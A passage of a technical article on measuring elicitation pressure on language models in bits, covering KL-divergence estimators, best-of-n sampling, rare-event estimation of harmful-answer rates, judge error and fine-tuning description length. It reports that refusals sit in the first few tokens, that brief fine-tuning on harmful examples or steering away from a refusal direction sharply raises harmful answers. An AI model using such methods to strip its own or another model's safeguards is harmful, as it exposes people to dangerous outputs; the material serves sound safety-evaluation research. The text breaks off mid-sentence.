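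It is safest to measure KL divergence over the same unit as the behaviour rate. If the rate is a share of runs, only the KL divergence of a whole run is comparable with the minimum KL. A tester could try to remove the effect of wording by treating all runs with the same commands and file edits as one outcome. By the data-processing inequality, this cannot raise the KL divergence. But the tester would then need the total probability of all texts that lead to the same actions, which is much harder to estimate than the probability of one text.

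### Where in an answer the divergence falls

Safety training changes the opening of an answer far more than the rest. To show this, Qi and colleagues paired their 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. At each token of those answers, they calculated the KL divergence of a chat model from its pretrained version. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

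The models' refusals were correspondingly uniform. Llama's chat version began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". These openings alone account for much of the safety. When the researchers made the pretrained Llama model start its answers with "I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 16.4 per cent, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1 per cent.

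Another model wrote the harmful answers in this experiment, so the per-token values don't add up to the KL divergence of an answer. They show how much the two models differ once a harmful answer is under way. In a second experiment, which is closer to elicitation, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, sampled answers from the fine-tuned model and measured its divergence from the original. The chain rule applies here because the fine-tuned model wrote the answers itself. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens, and they appeared quickly. The rate of harmful answers was 22.4 per cent after two training steps and 76.4 per cent after four.

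*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found a similar pattern less directly, using 512 ordinary conversations with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers replaced the chat model's activations in a middle layer with the pretrained model's. The resulting KL divergence was more than three times as high over tokens 2 to 10 as over full answers.

Young explains the concentration by considering where a token can still affect the outcome. Suppose an answer's harmfulness depends only on whether it opens with a refusal. No token after the opening can then change the expected harm. Young proves that, at each position, the part of the training gradient that reduces harm equals the covariance between the expected harm once the token is known and the gradient of the token's log-probability. This covariance is zero beyond the "harm horizon", the point at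 which the harm is settled. For weak training pressure, the KL divergence at each position is then at most roughly proportional to the "harm information" there, the average squared change in expected harm when the token appears.

The zero-gradient result holds only if the early tokens completely determine whether the answer is harmful. Two words evidently don't, since the pretrained Llama model still gave harmful answers 16.4 per cent of the time after "I cannot". The result for the KL divergence also applies only to small changes to the model. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a different explanation, which doesn't depend on the form of the training objective. A language model tends to continue an answer the way it began. When this holds, the gradients at late positions are small, so an update mainly changes the model's predictions at early positions.

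The pattern isn't universal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding how to respond. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment and peaks near the token that gives the decision. This fits Young's account, in which the location of the divergence depends on where the model decides. The training recipe also affects later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged curriculum raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, measured as a difference in log-probability. Qi and colleagues increased the late divergence by training Llama on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. They tested the model's safety separately, because KL divergence is a "neutral measure" that doesn't distinguish safer changes from more dangerous ones.

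Divergence is distributed differently across the answer after other kinds of training. *Sparse but Critical* compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was near zero at more than 83 per cent of token positions under one training method and more than 98 per cent under another. On average it was highest near the start and rose slightly again at the end, though individual answers varied widely. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions throughout the answer.

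A tester therefore can't assume how the divergence is spread across token positions and needs to plot it. Leaving out the first few tokens could remove most of the elicitation pressure from the measurement. The opening of the response needs particular care with prefills, because the tester writes it.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

The standard estimators all start from the ratio r = π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x), calculated for outputs sampled from the modified policy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three of them:

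$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r.$$

The first is the plain log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. It is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is correct, but single values can be negative and they vary widely. The second is never negative, but it is biased. The third adds r − 1 to the first. The expected value of r − 1 is normally zero, so this makes every value non-negative without introducing bias. Schulman tried the estimators on pairs of normal distributions, with these results as multiples of the true KL divergence:

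| Estimator | Bias at 0.005 nats | Standard deviation at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Standard deviation at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k₂ | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k₃ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The standard deviations are for single samples. To get a standard error of 10 per cent when the true value is 0.005 nats, a tester needs about 40,000 samples with k₁ but only about 200 with k₃. At 0.5 nats the numbers are 400 and 290, so k₃ loses most of its advantage.

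Elicitation often involves much larger divergences, at which k₃ can fail. Suppose the reference policy shows a behaviour once in 1,024 answers, and the modified policy is the reference policy conditioned on that behaviour. Every output of the modified policy then has r = 1/1,024, so k₁ gives the correct value of 6.93 nats from a single sample, while k₂ gives 24.0 nats and k₃ gives 5.93. k₃ is too low because r − 1 has an expected value of zero only if the modified policy can produce everything that the reference policy can.

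Amini and colleagues found a similar problem in a real model. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews, and drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. k₁ averaged 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one sample per prompt. k₃ averaged 6.28 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k₃'s bias to numerical instability, and its variance to rare negative reviews that were much more probable before the fine-tuning. The gap between the averages implies that r averaged about 0.52 in their samples instead of 1.

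Their own estimator uses the chain rule. At each position in a sampled answer, it calculates the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, whereas k₁ uses only the sampled token. The sum of these values is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of k₁, a result of the technique called Rao–Blackwellization. In the film-review experiment the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, so the tester needs about half as many samples for the same precision. The method requires no extra runs of the model, but it requires every next-token probability, which an outside tester may not be able to get. If only the sampled tokens' probabilities are available, k₁ is the safer choice.

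KL figures in training logs need checking, because an estimator can be right for training and wrong for reporting. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that differentiating k₂ gives the correct gradient for reducing the KL divergence, although its value is wrong, while k₁ has the correct value but the wrong gradient. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k₃ estimates neither direction of the KL divergence if the tokens come from anywhere other than the sampling policy. A tester could in principle reweight old samples to match the new policy, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that whole-sequence weights have high variance when the sequences are long.

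An estimate is clearly bad if the average is negative, or if it is below the minimum KL for the observed rise in the behaviour rate when both come from the same inputs. An average r far from 1 means k₃ is unreliable, either because the samples have missed outputs that the reference policy often gives or because the modified policy excludes them. If the estimate jumps as samples accumulate, a few outputs are probably dominating it. Testers can also compare the reference policy with itself, which should give zero. Any other result points to a fault in the set-up, such as a difference in how the two runs format the prompt. To calculate the margin of error, testers should resample whole prompts, because even a thousand answers to one prompt can't show how the divergence varies between prompts.

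## Converting best-of-n sampling into bits

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest of the four methods to convert, because a tester can often work out its KL divergence without seeing any token probabilities. The modified policy is the distribution of the winner, the draw that the scorer ranks highest. If no two outputs can tie, its KL divergence from the reference policy depends only on n, the number of draws:

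$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}\ \text{nats}.$$

We can derive the formula from each output's rank u, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 throughout. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density at u is the derivative of this, nuⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an output with rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹, a ratio that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives. When n is 1,000, an output at the very top becomes 1,000 times as probable and one at the 99.9th percentile 368 times as probable, but one at the 99th percentile becomes only 0.04 times as probable.

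The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the integral equals −1/n. The result is 1.8 nats for 16 draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Each doubling of n adds slightly less than one bit, so 20 bits would take nearly 3 million draws. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) names this slow growth as the main limitation of best-of-n.

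The KL divergence depends greatly on the order of the two policies. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the formula as n − 1 − ln n when the reference policy comes first. For 1,000 draws, that is 992 nats, compared with 5.9 in the other order, because best-of-n makes most ordinary outputs almost impossible.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

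For years, papers on training from human feedback gave the formula as the exact KL divergence. OpenAI's post added the condition that no single output has positive probability. Language models don't meet this condition, since their outputs come from a finite set of texts. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that the formula is an upper bound and can be far too high. In its simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n gives the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the KL divergence can never exceed 1 bit, but the formula gives 8.5 bits for 1,000 draws.

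We can show that the formula isn't too low by arranging the outputs along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, giving each a length equal to its probability. Drawing an output is then the same as picking a random point on the line and taking the output it falls on, and best-of-n keeps the highest of n points. The KL divergence of the highest point's distribution from that of a single random point is exactly the value the formula gives. By the data-processing inequality, keeping only the output and discarding the point's exact position can't raise the divergence. Mroueh's proof uses the same approach with a different random variable. It also covers scorers that produce ties, as long as the tester breaks them at random.

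The formula's error depends on ε, the winning output's probability under the reference policy. The formula is accurate when nε is far below 1. When nε is large, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by about ln(nε) nats, which has no upper limit. They also prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats if no output has a probability above δ. For 1,000 draws, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above 5 in a billion.

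Long answers sampled at temperature 1 usually meet that condition, but short ones may not. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula already gave too high a value at about 20 draws. However, a stock refusal barely affects the formula's accuracy if it scores lowest, because it is almost never selected.

Ties, which are common in evaluations, have the same effect as repeated answers. If a judge gives marks from 1 to 5 and 1 per cent of ordinary answers get a 5, the KL divergence can't exceed 6.6 bits, however many answers the tester draws. Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimator that uses the winner's probability, but it assumes that every output has a different score. With a coarse scale and random tie-breaking, the tester can instead calculate the divergence exactly from the share of ordinary answers at each mark.

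Beirami and colleagues point out that an overestimate is cautious for a developer who wants to show that best-of-n has changed a model only slightly. But if a tester wants to show that the model withstood strong pressure, the formula's overestimate would make the test seem stronger than it was.

### Different figures for the same draws

Even with no ties, a tester can report the same experiment in several kinds of bits. The simplest figure is log₂ n, which is 10.0 for 1,000 draws. The KL divergence is lower, at 8.5 bits. OpenAI's post calls ln n, the same figure as log₂ n but in nats, the naive guess for the KL divergence, since best-of-n roughly selects the top 1/n of the distribution. The guess would be right if best-of-n did exactly that, but there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 draws is in the top thousandth.

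The winner's expected optimization power is higher than either, and equals the nth harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, in nats. For 1,000 draws, that is 7.49 nats, or 10.8 bits.

| Draws | log₂ n | KL divergence, no ties | Expected optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 bits | 2.6 bits | 4.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 8.5 bits | 10.8 bits |
| 60,000 | 15.9 bits | 14.4 bits | 16.7 bits |

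Subtracting the 1.44 bits that a single draw scores on average leaves 9.4 bits for 1,000 draws, a fourth possible answer. The highest and lowest of the four differ by 2.3 bits, or a factor of nearly five in probability. All four are correct, but only the KL divergence also applies to fine-tuned or steered models, so it is the one to use when comparing methods.

The stopping rule also affects the KL divergence. Instead of fixing n, a tester can draw until an answer's score passes a threshold. Best-of-1,000 beats a fresh ordinary answer 99.9 per cent of the time. By Beirami and colleagues' formulas, a threshold rule that wins equally often has a KL divergence of 9.0 bits, compared with 8.5 for best-of-1,000, but needs only about 500 draws on average. A tester can also choose among the n draws at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* analyses this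 "soft" variant, whose KL divergence ranges from zero to the best-of-n value, depending on how strongly the odds favour high scores.

### A judge that answers yes or no

Many elicitation tests use a judge that only decides whether the behaviour occurred. Suppose the reference policy shows the behaviour once in 10,000 answers, and the tester keeps an answer with the behaviour if there is one and a random answer otherwise. The chance that n answers include at least one with the behaviour is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which reaches one half at about 6,931 answers.

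For 6,931 draws, the formula gives 11.3 bits, but the true KL divergence is 5.6 bits, the minimum for the resulting rise in the behaviour rate. The judge scores all hits equally and all misses equally, so selection changes only the behaviour rate and the KL efficiency is exactly 100 per cent.

| Draws | Chance of a hit | Formula | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 5.2 bits | 0.05 bits |
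| 1,000 | 9.5% | 8.5 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 6,931 | 50% | 11.3 bits | 5.6 bits |
| 10,000 | 63% | 11.8 bits | 7.5 bits |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 15.2 bits | 13.3 bits |

The formula would be right for a scorer that ranked answers with the behaviour above answers without it and also ranked them within each group. The behaviour rate would still be one half, but the KL efficiency would fall to 50 per cent. In the half of the trials where no answer shows the behaviour, this scorer selects the highest-ranked harmless answer out of thousands, and that selection accounts for almost all of the extra 5.7 bits.

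A tester can estimate the chance of a hit for many values of n from one batch. If M of K answers show the behaviour, an unbiased estimate for n draws is

$$1 - \binom{K-M}{n}\Big/\binom{K}{n},$$

the share of all possible sets of n answers from the batch that contain at least one hit. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to score models on tasks with yes-or-no rewards. Four hits in 10,000 answers give a 34 per cent chance that 1,000 draws would include one.

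If the tester never sees the behaviour, the KL divergence of the search is unknown, because it depends on the behaviour's true rate. Ten thousand draws amount to 7.5 bits if the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 answers, but only 0.12 bits if it occurs once in a million. After 10,000 clean draws, the tester can also report a more useful figure based on the upper limit on the rate, which is about 3 in 10,000. At that limit, any method would need a KL divergence of at least 11.7 bits to make the behaviour certain on that prompt.

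### Estimating a very small reference rate

All these calculations need the reference rate, which is hard to measure when it is tiny. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring a rate of about 1 in 100,000 takes around a million samples. That would produce about ten hits and a standard error of 32 per cent. The error is only about 0.5 bits, since a twofold error in the rate changes the KL needed for certainty by one bit. But drawing a million samples for each of several hundred prompts still takes a lot of compute.

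A tester who samples until the behaviour first appears can estimate −ln p directly, where p is the probability that a sample shows the behaviour. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the behaviour first appears on sample M, the harmonic number of M − 1 is an unbiased estimate of −ln p, in nats. A first appearance on sample 6,931 gives 9.4 nats, or 13.6 bits. For a rare behaviour, a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.9 bits, so the tester should average a dozen or more estimates.

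Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing with a single answer per prompt can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. For each request they took one greedy answer (temperature 0) and 10,000 samples at temperature 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

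| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers drew few samples per request, but to more requests when they drew 1,000. The comparison with greedy answers doesn't isolate the effect of drawing more samples, because the researchers also raised the temperature.

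Their main contribution is a cheaper way to estimate the rates, using importance sampling. Instead of sampling from the reference policy, the tester samples from a proposal q, a second policy that shows the behaviour more often, and corrects for the difference with weights. For k samples from the proposal, the estimated rate is

$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i),$$

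where h is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if it doesn't. If half of the proposal's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as probable as under the reference policy, the estimated rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

For the proposal, Angell and colleagues steered each model away from refusing. They found the direction in its activations that best separates harmful from harmless requests and removed part of the activation along it. Steering too strongly makes harmful answers common but unlike those of the original model, which makes the importance weights vary wildly. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they mixed the two models' token probabilities and switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the steering strength, mixture and switching point on a tenth of the requests, then used the same settings for every request.

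The estimates largely agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In the best cases, 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination in two of the models, on 20 ordinary questions for each trait. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

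Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, explain savings of this size. The number of samples required is roughly e^D, where D is the KL divergence in nats from the target distribution to the proposal. For rare events, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) takes the target to be the original distribution restricted to the event, which here is the reference policy conditioned on the behaviour. If the tester samples from the reference policy itself, D is −ln p, so the number required is about 1/p, enough for one hit on average. Using 10 to 20 times fewer samples corresponds to a proposal that is 3.3 to 4.3 bits closer to the target. The rule gives only the order of magnitude, and an estimate accurate to 10 per cent needs about 100 hits when sampling directly. D is not the elicitation pressure on the steered model,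 which the tester can estimate separately by averaging the log-ratios of the same samples.

The smallest estimates deserve some suspicion. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 direct samples used for comparison contain one hit on average, and a single hit is compatible with any rate from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000, a range of nearly 8 bits. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is noisy for rare behaviours, and they left out requests with no hits. For one request to Phi-4 they report a rate of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling. Importance sampling can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the original model sometimes gives but the steered model almost never does, which makes the estimate too low without any sign of the error in the samples.

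A precise rate for one wording may be a poor guide to the rate for another. The researchers had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For a request to Phi-4 about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate rose from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent with the worst paraphrase. On a subset of 100 requests, 100 draws from Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful answer to 11 per cent of the original wordings and 61 per cent of the worst paraphrases. Still, using the rates for 30 per cent of the paraphrases, the researchers predicted fairly accurately how likely the rest were to include one with a rate above a given threshold.

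Steering the model with this method requires access to its weights. Splitting methods, which physicists developed for simulating particles, leave the model unchanged. They reach a rare event through a series of more likely stages. For example, four stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each lead to an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* samples from the original model throughout and shifts the sampling budget during generation, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique.

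### When the judge errs as often as the model misbehaves

A judge that is right 99.9 per cent of the time sounds reliable, but it can be nearly useless for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Let θ be the true rate, s the share of real cases that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate of flagged answers, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, is

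$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

With θ at 1 in 10,000, s at 0.9 and f at 1 in 1,000, the judge flags 10.9 answers in 10,000. A tester who takes this as the reference rate concludes that making the behaviour certain takes 9.8 bits, when the true figure is 13.3. Missed cases matter much less, since a judge that overlooked half of the real cases would add only one bit of error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same imbalance in content moderation, where false alarms contribute f/θ to the relative error and so dominate when θ is small.

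The same errors limit best-of-n. Only 8 per cent of the flagged answers are real cases, so the tester mostly selects answers that the judge wrongly flagged, and the behaviour rate can't rise above 8 per cent however many answers the tester draws. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the KL divergence approaches 9.8 bits as n grows. The minimum for a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 8 per cent is only 0.7 bits, so the KL efficiency is 7 per cent.

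False alarms especially inflate counts of requests with at least one hit. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 per cent of the requests in Angell and colleagues' experiment would show a hit even for a model that never misbehaved. Olmo-3-7B had a hit on only 17.9 per cent of requests, so the judge can't have erred that often on its answers. If errors are equally likely on every request, the judge wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of them. Errors could be more frequent for a model that often begins to comply and then gives nothing useful. The researchers list the judge's fallibility among their limitations.

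The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the equation for θ:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

The correction is exact if the tester knows s and f, but estimating f precisely enough is hard. Ten false alarms among 10,000 human-labelled harmless answers give f a standard error of 3 in 10,000, three times the rate the tester wants to measure. Reducing the standard error to a third of that rate would take about a million labelled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also finds that the correction becomes unstable as the judge gets worse.

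Having people read the flagged answers takes much less work. In 100,000 samples, the judge in this example flags about 109, of which about nine are real. Reading them removes the false alarms, so the only errors left are the real cases the judge missed.

Independent human labels matter most when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of customer-transaction agents, argues that without such labels a flagged rate of zero places no limit on the true rate, because the judge may miss every case. If labels show that the judge catches one case in five, the upper limit on the true rate after 10,000 clean samples rises from 3 to 15 in 10,000, and the lower bound on the KL needed to make the behaviour certain falls from 11.7 bits to 9.4. A very rare behaviour yields few cases to label, so the tester may have to produce them with a steered or fine-tuned model and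 assume that the judge catches the original model's cases equally often.

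## Converting fine-tuning into bits

Fine-tuning produces a second set of weights, so a tester can estimate the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original directly from sampled answers. Counting training steps can't replace this estimate, because the same number of steps can add very different amounts of KL. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's chat version on harmful examples, the first two steps raised the minimum KL by 0.6 bits and the next two raised it by another 3.2 bits.

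Researchers who study fine-tuning often use bits to measure how much information the training has to supply, expressed as the length of a message. This message length, like the program length of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, is different from KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs move. A short message can move the outputs much further than a long one.

Suppose a tester trains a chat model on a single question with a short answer in capital letters. The original model gave that answer once in 1,024 attempts, so specifying it takes 10 bits. After training, the model writes every answer in capitals, which it used to do once in a million answers. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is 19.9 bits per answer, or nearly 20,000 bits over a thousand answers.

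Suppose the tester instead trains the model on 10,000 invented ten-digit telephone numbers. If the model could only guess the digits before training, each number takes 33.2 bits to specify, or 332,000 bits in all. If one prompt in a million asks for one of these numbers and the model's other answers stay the same, the average KL divergence is about 0.00003 bits per answer.

The two quantities nearly coincide when the message has to convey only one answer. Suppose two people have copies of the reference model, and one of them also has the fine-tuned model. With a shared random seed, both can generate the same numbered list of reference answers. The person with the fine-tuned model picks an answer using a rule that makes the choice follow the fine-tuned model's distribution, and sends only its number. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this method that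 sends at most KL + log₂(1 + KL) + 5 bits on average. For a KL divergence of 5.6 bits, this limit is 13.3 bits. KL divergence is therefore roughly the number of bits needed to select one fine-tuned answer from the reference model's answers.

### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures message length with prequential coding. Alice has training questions and their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both start with the same model and the same training algorithm. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, which takes −log₂ p bits if the model gives that answer probability p. Both then train their copies on that answer, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the second. They repeat this until Bob has all the answers and an identical trained model, although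 Alice never sent any weights.

The total cost is the sum of the losses on the first pass through the data, each recorded before the model trains on that example. Part of this cost is for detail that the model can't use again. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the final model would need to encode the same number of new answers from the same source. The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

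$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \; - \; n\,L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here ℓ is the loss on example i under the weights θ_{i−1} from just before the model trained on it, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. Suppose a tester trains on four examples, and the final model has a test loss of 0.4 bits.

| Example | First-pass loss | Final test loss | Excess |
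|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 0.4 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.4 bits | 0.6 bits |
| 3 | 0.5 bits | 0.4 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 4 | 0.5 bits | 0.4 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Total | 5 bits | 1.6 bits | 3.4 bits |

Alice sends 5 bits, of which 3.4 count as generalizable information. Three-quarters of that comes from the first example.

Random labels have an EDL of about zero. If the answers to 1,000 questions are coin flips, Alice sends 1,000 bits, and the final model's test loss is still one bit per answer. EDL can be negative, because a model that memorizes the coin flips may become overconfident about new ones. If its test loss is 1.2 bits per answer, the EDL is 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL can't be negative if no training step makes the model worse on average at predicting new data.

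Fine-tuning can change a model's outputs even when EDL is zero. If the test questions ask only for the telephone numbers of people who were not on the training list, the 10,000 memorized numbers add nothing to EDL, even though the model's answer about anyone on the list has moved by 33.2 bits.

A yes-or-no label can provide more than one bit. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. If the correct answer is "yes", the label provides 10 bits by eliminating all the other rules. Donoway and colleagues use this kind of case to explain how a single example can bring out a capability. In their account, the model already has several possible ways of responding, and the example shows which one to use. They also write that the mutual information between the label and the rule can equal the full uncertainty about the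 rule even when the label has little entropy, which is impossible because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable. Before the learner sees the answer, the expected gain in this case is only about 0.01 bits, because the answer will almost certainly be "no". But a tester who chooses the training examples can pick the one that provides 10 bits.

### How EDL relates to KL divergence

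Qiu and colleagues split the expected cost of a prequential code into the entropy of the data and the KL divergence of the data's source from the model at each step. Applying the same split to EDL cancels the entropy. With P* for the distribution of answers in the data, π_i for the policy after i examples and π for the final policy, the expected EDL is the average of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, \pi)\Big].$$

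If the final policy matches the source exactly, the second term disappears and P* equals π. The first term of the sum is then KL(π ‖ π_ref), the displacement on the training prompts, and the later terms add the extra bits that result from learning gradually. In this case, the expected EDL is therefore at least the KL divergence per answer on those prompts. The bound does not apply to other prompts. In the example with capital letters, the displacement is 10 bits on the training question and almost 20 on the rest.

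EDL also depends on the route that training takes. Suppose a lower learning rate gives first-pass losses of 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 bits, and further passes through the data produce the same final model as before. The KL divergence hasn't changed, but the EDL has risen from 3.4 to 7.4 bits. Batching has a similar effect, because EDL counts every example in a batch at its loss before the update. If each of the four examples has a loss of 3 bits under the original model, and the tester trains on them as a single batch until the test loss reaches 0.4, the EDL is 10.4 bits. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a real difference in how efficiently training procedures extract information, and advise holding the procedure fixed in any comparison. Fixing the procedure is reasonable for a study of learning, but the need to do so rules out EDL as a common unit for different elicitation methods.

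The subtraction also means that EDL doesn't correspond to a code that anyone could use to reconstruct the model. Bob can't rebuild the model from 3.4 bits, since Alice had to send 5. Qiu and colleagues consider a similar measure, which subtracts the final model's loss on the training data instead of its test loss, and call it a non-rigorous estimate of the information in the model for the same reason.

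In requential coding, an alternative to prequential coding, a student model generates candidate training data and a teacher model chooses among them by the numbered-list method. The message grows only where the two models' predictions differ, so its length is close to the sum of their KL divergences over training. The advantage is clearest for a model trained on samples of its own outputs. If each of 1,000 answers has an entropy of 250 bits, a prequential code needs about 250,000 bits to send them, although the model learns nothing from them on average. A requential code needs only a small fixed number of bits per batch. A tester could in principle start the student at the reference policy and use the fine-tuned model as the teacher. The result would still be a message length, because it adds up the divergence over every training step.

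### How few bits a latent capability needs

Researchers can use EDL to distinguish elicitation, which brings out a capability the model already has, from teaching, which adds a new one. *Bits That Count*, the experimental companion to Donoway and colleagues' paper, finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a single example supplying only a few bits unlocked a large fraction of the model's maximum performance. The experiments covered tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

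Donoway and colleagues report that in elicitation the EDL per token falls steadily as the dataset grows, while in teaching it rises at first, as the model acquires pieces that are of little use until it has the others. To check that prior knowledge causes the difference, they gave a model the missing skill in advance, for example by teaching it multiplication in operator notation. Later training on the related task looked like elicitation and involved about 10 to 100 times less information.

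This is useful evidence about what a model can do in a safety evaluation. If a few bits of training bring out a dangerous capability, the model very probably had it already, and other people could bring it out with as little training. But these results measure task performance, and a safety case about a model's intentions needs evidence of how readily the model misbehaves. EDL also covers only supervised fine-tuning so far. In reinforcement learning, testers can track how far the policy moves in KL divergence during training, but Alice has no fixed list of correct answers to send.

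### Counting trained parameters

Another way to limit the message is to train only a few of the model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, but closing 95 per cent of it took between a few thousand and tens of thousands. If the pretrained model scored 20 per cent on a test and the fully fine-tuned one 80, closing half of the gap would raise the score to 50 per cent, and closing 95 per cent of it would raise the score to 77. A logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

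The message can be no larger than the storage size of the parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, and 10,000 can hold 160,000. Sender and receiver can agree in advance on the random choice of parameters, so that choice adds no bits. Training probably uses much less information than these limits allow. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters (small trainable add-ons to a frozen model) start to fall behind full fine-tuning when they have to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation, or about 1 bit per parameter in teaching.

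The number of trained parameters puts no comparable limit on how far fine-tuning can move the model's output distribution. If a tester trains only the coefficient of a steering vector, which is a single parameter, the KL divergence can be anything from zero to hundreds of bits, depending on the coefficient's final value.

### Compressing the adapter

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measure the message after training, by compressing what the model learned. They use LoRA, a common method that represents the weight change as a product of small matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. They train an adapter once, compress it to various sizes, load each version back into the frozen model and measure how much of the improvement survives:

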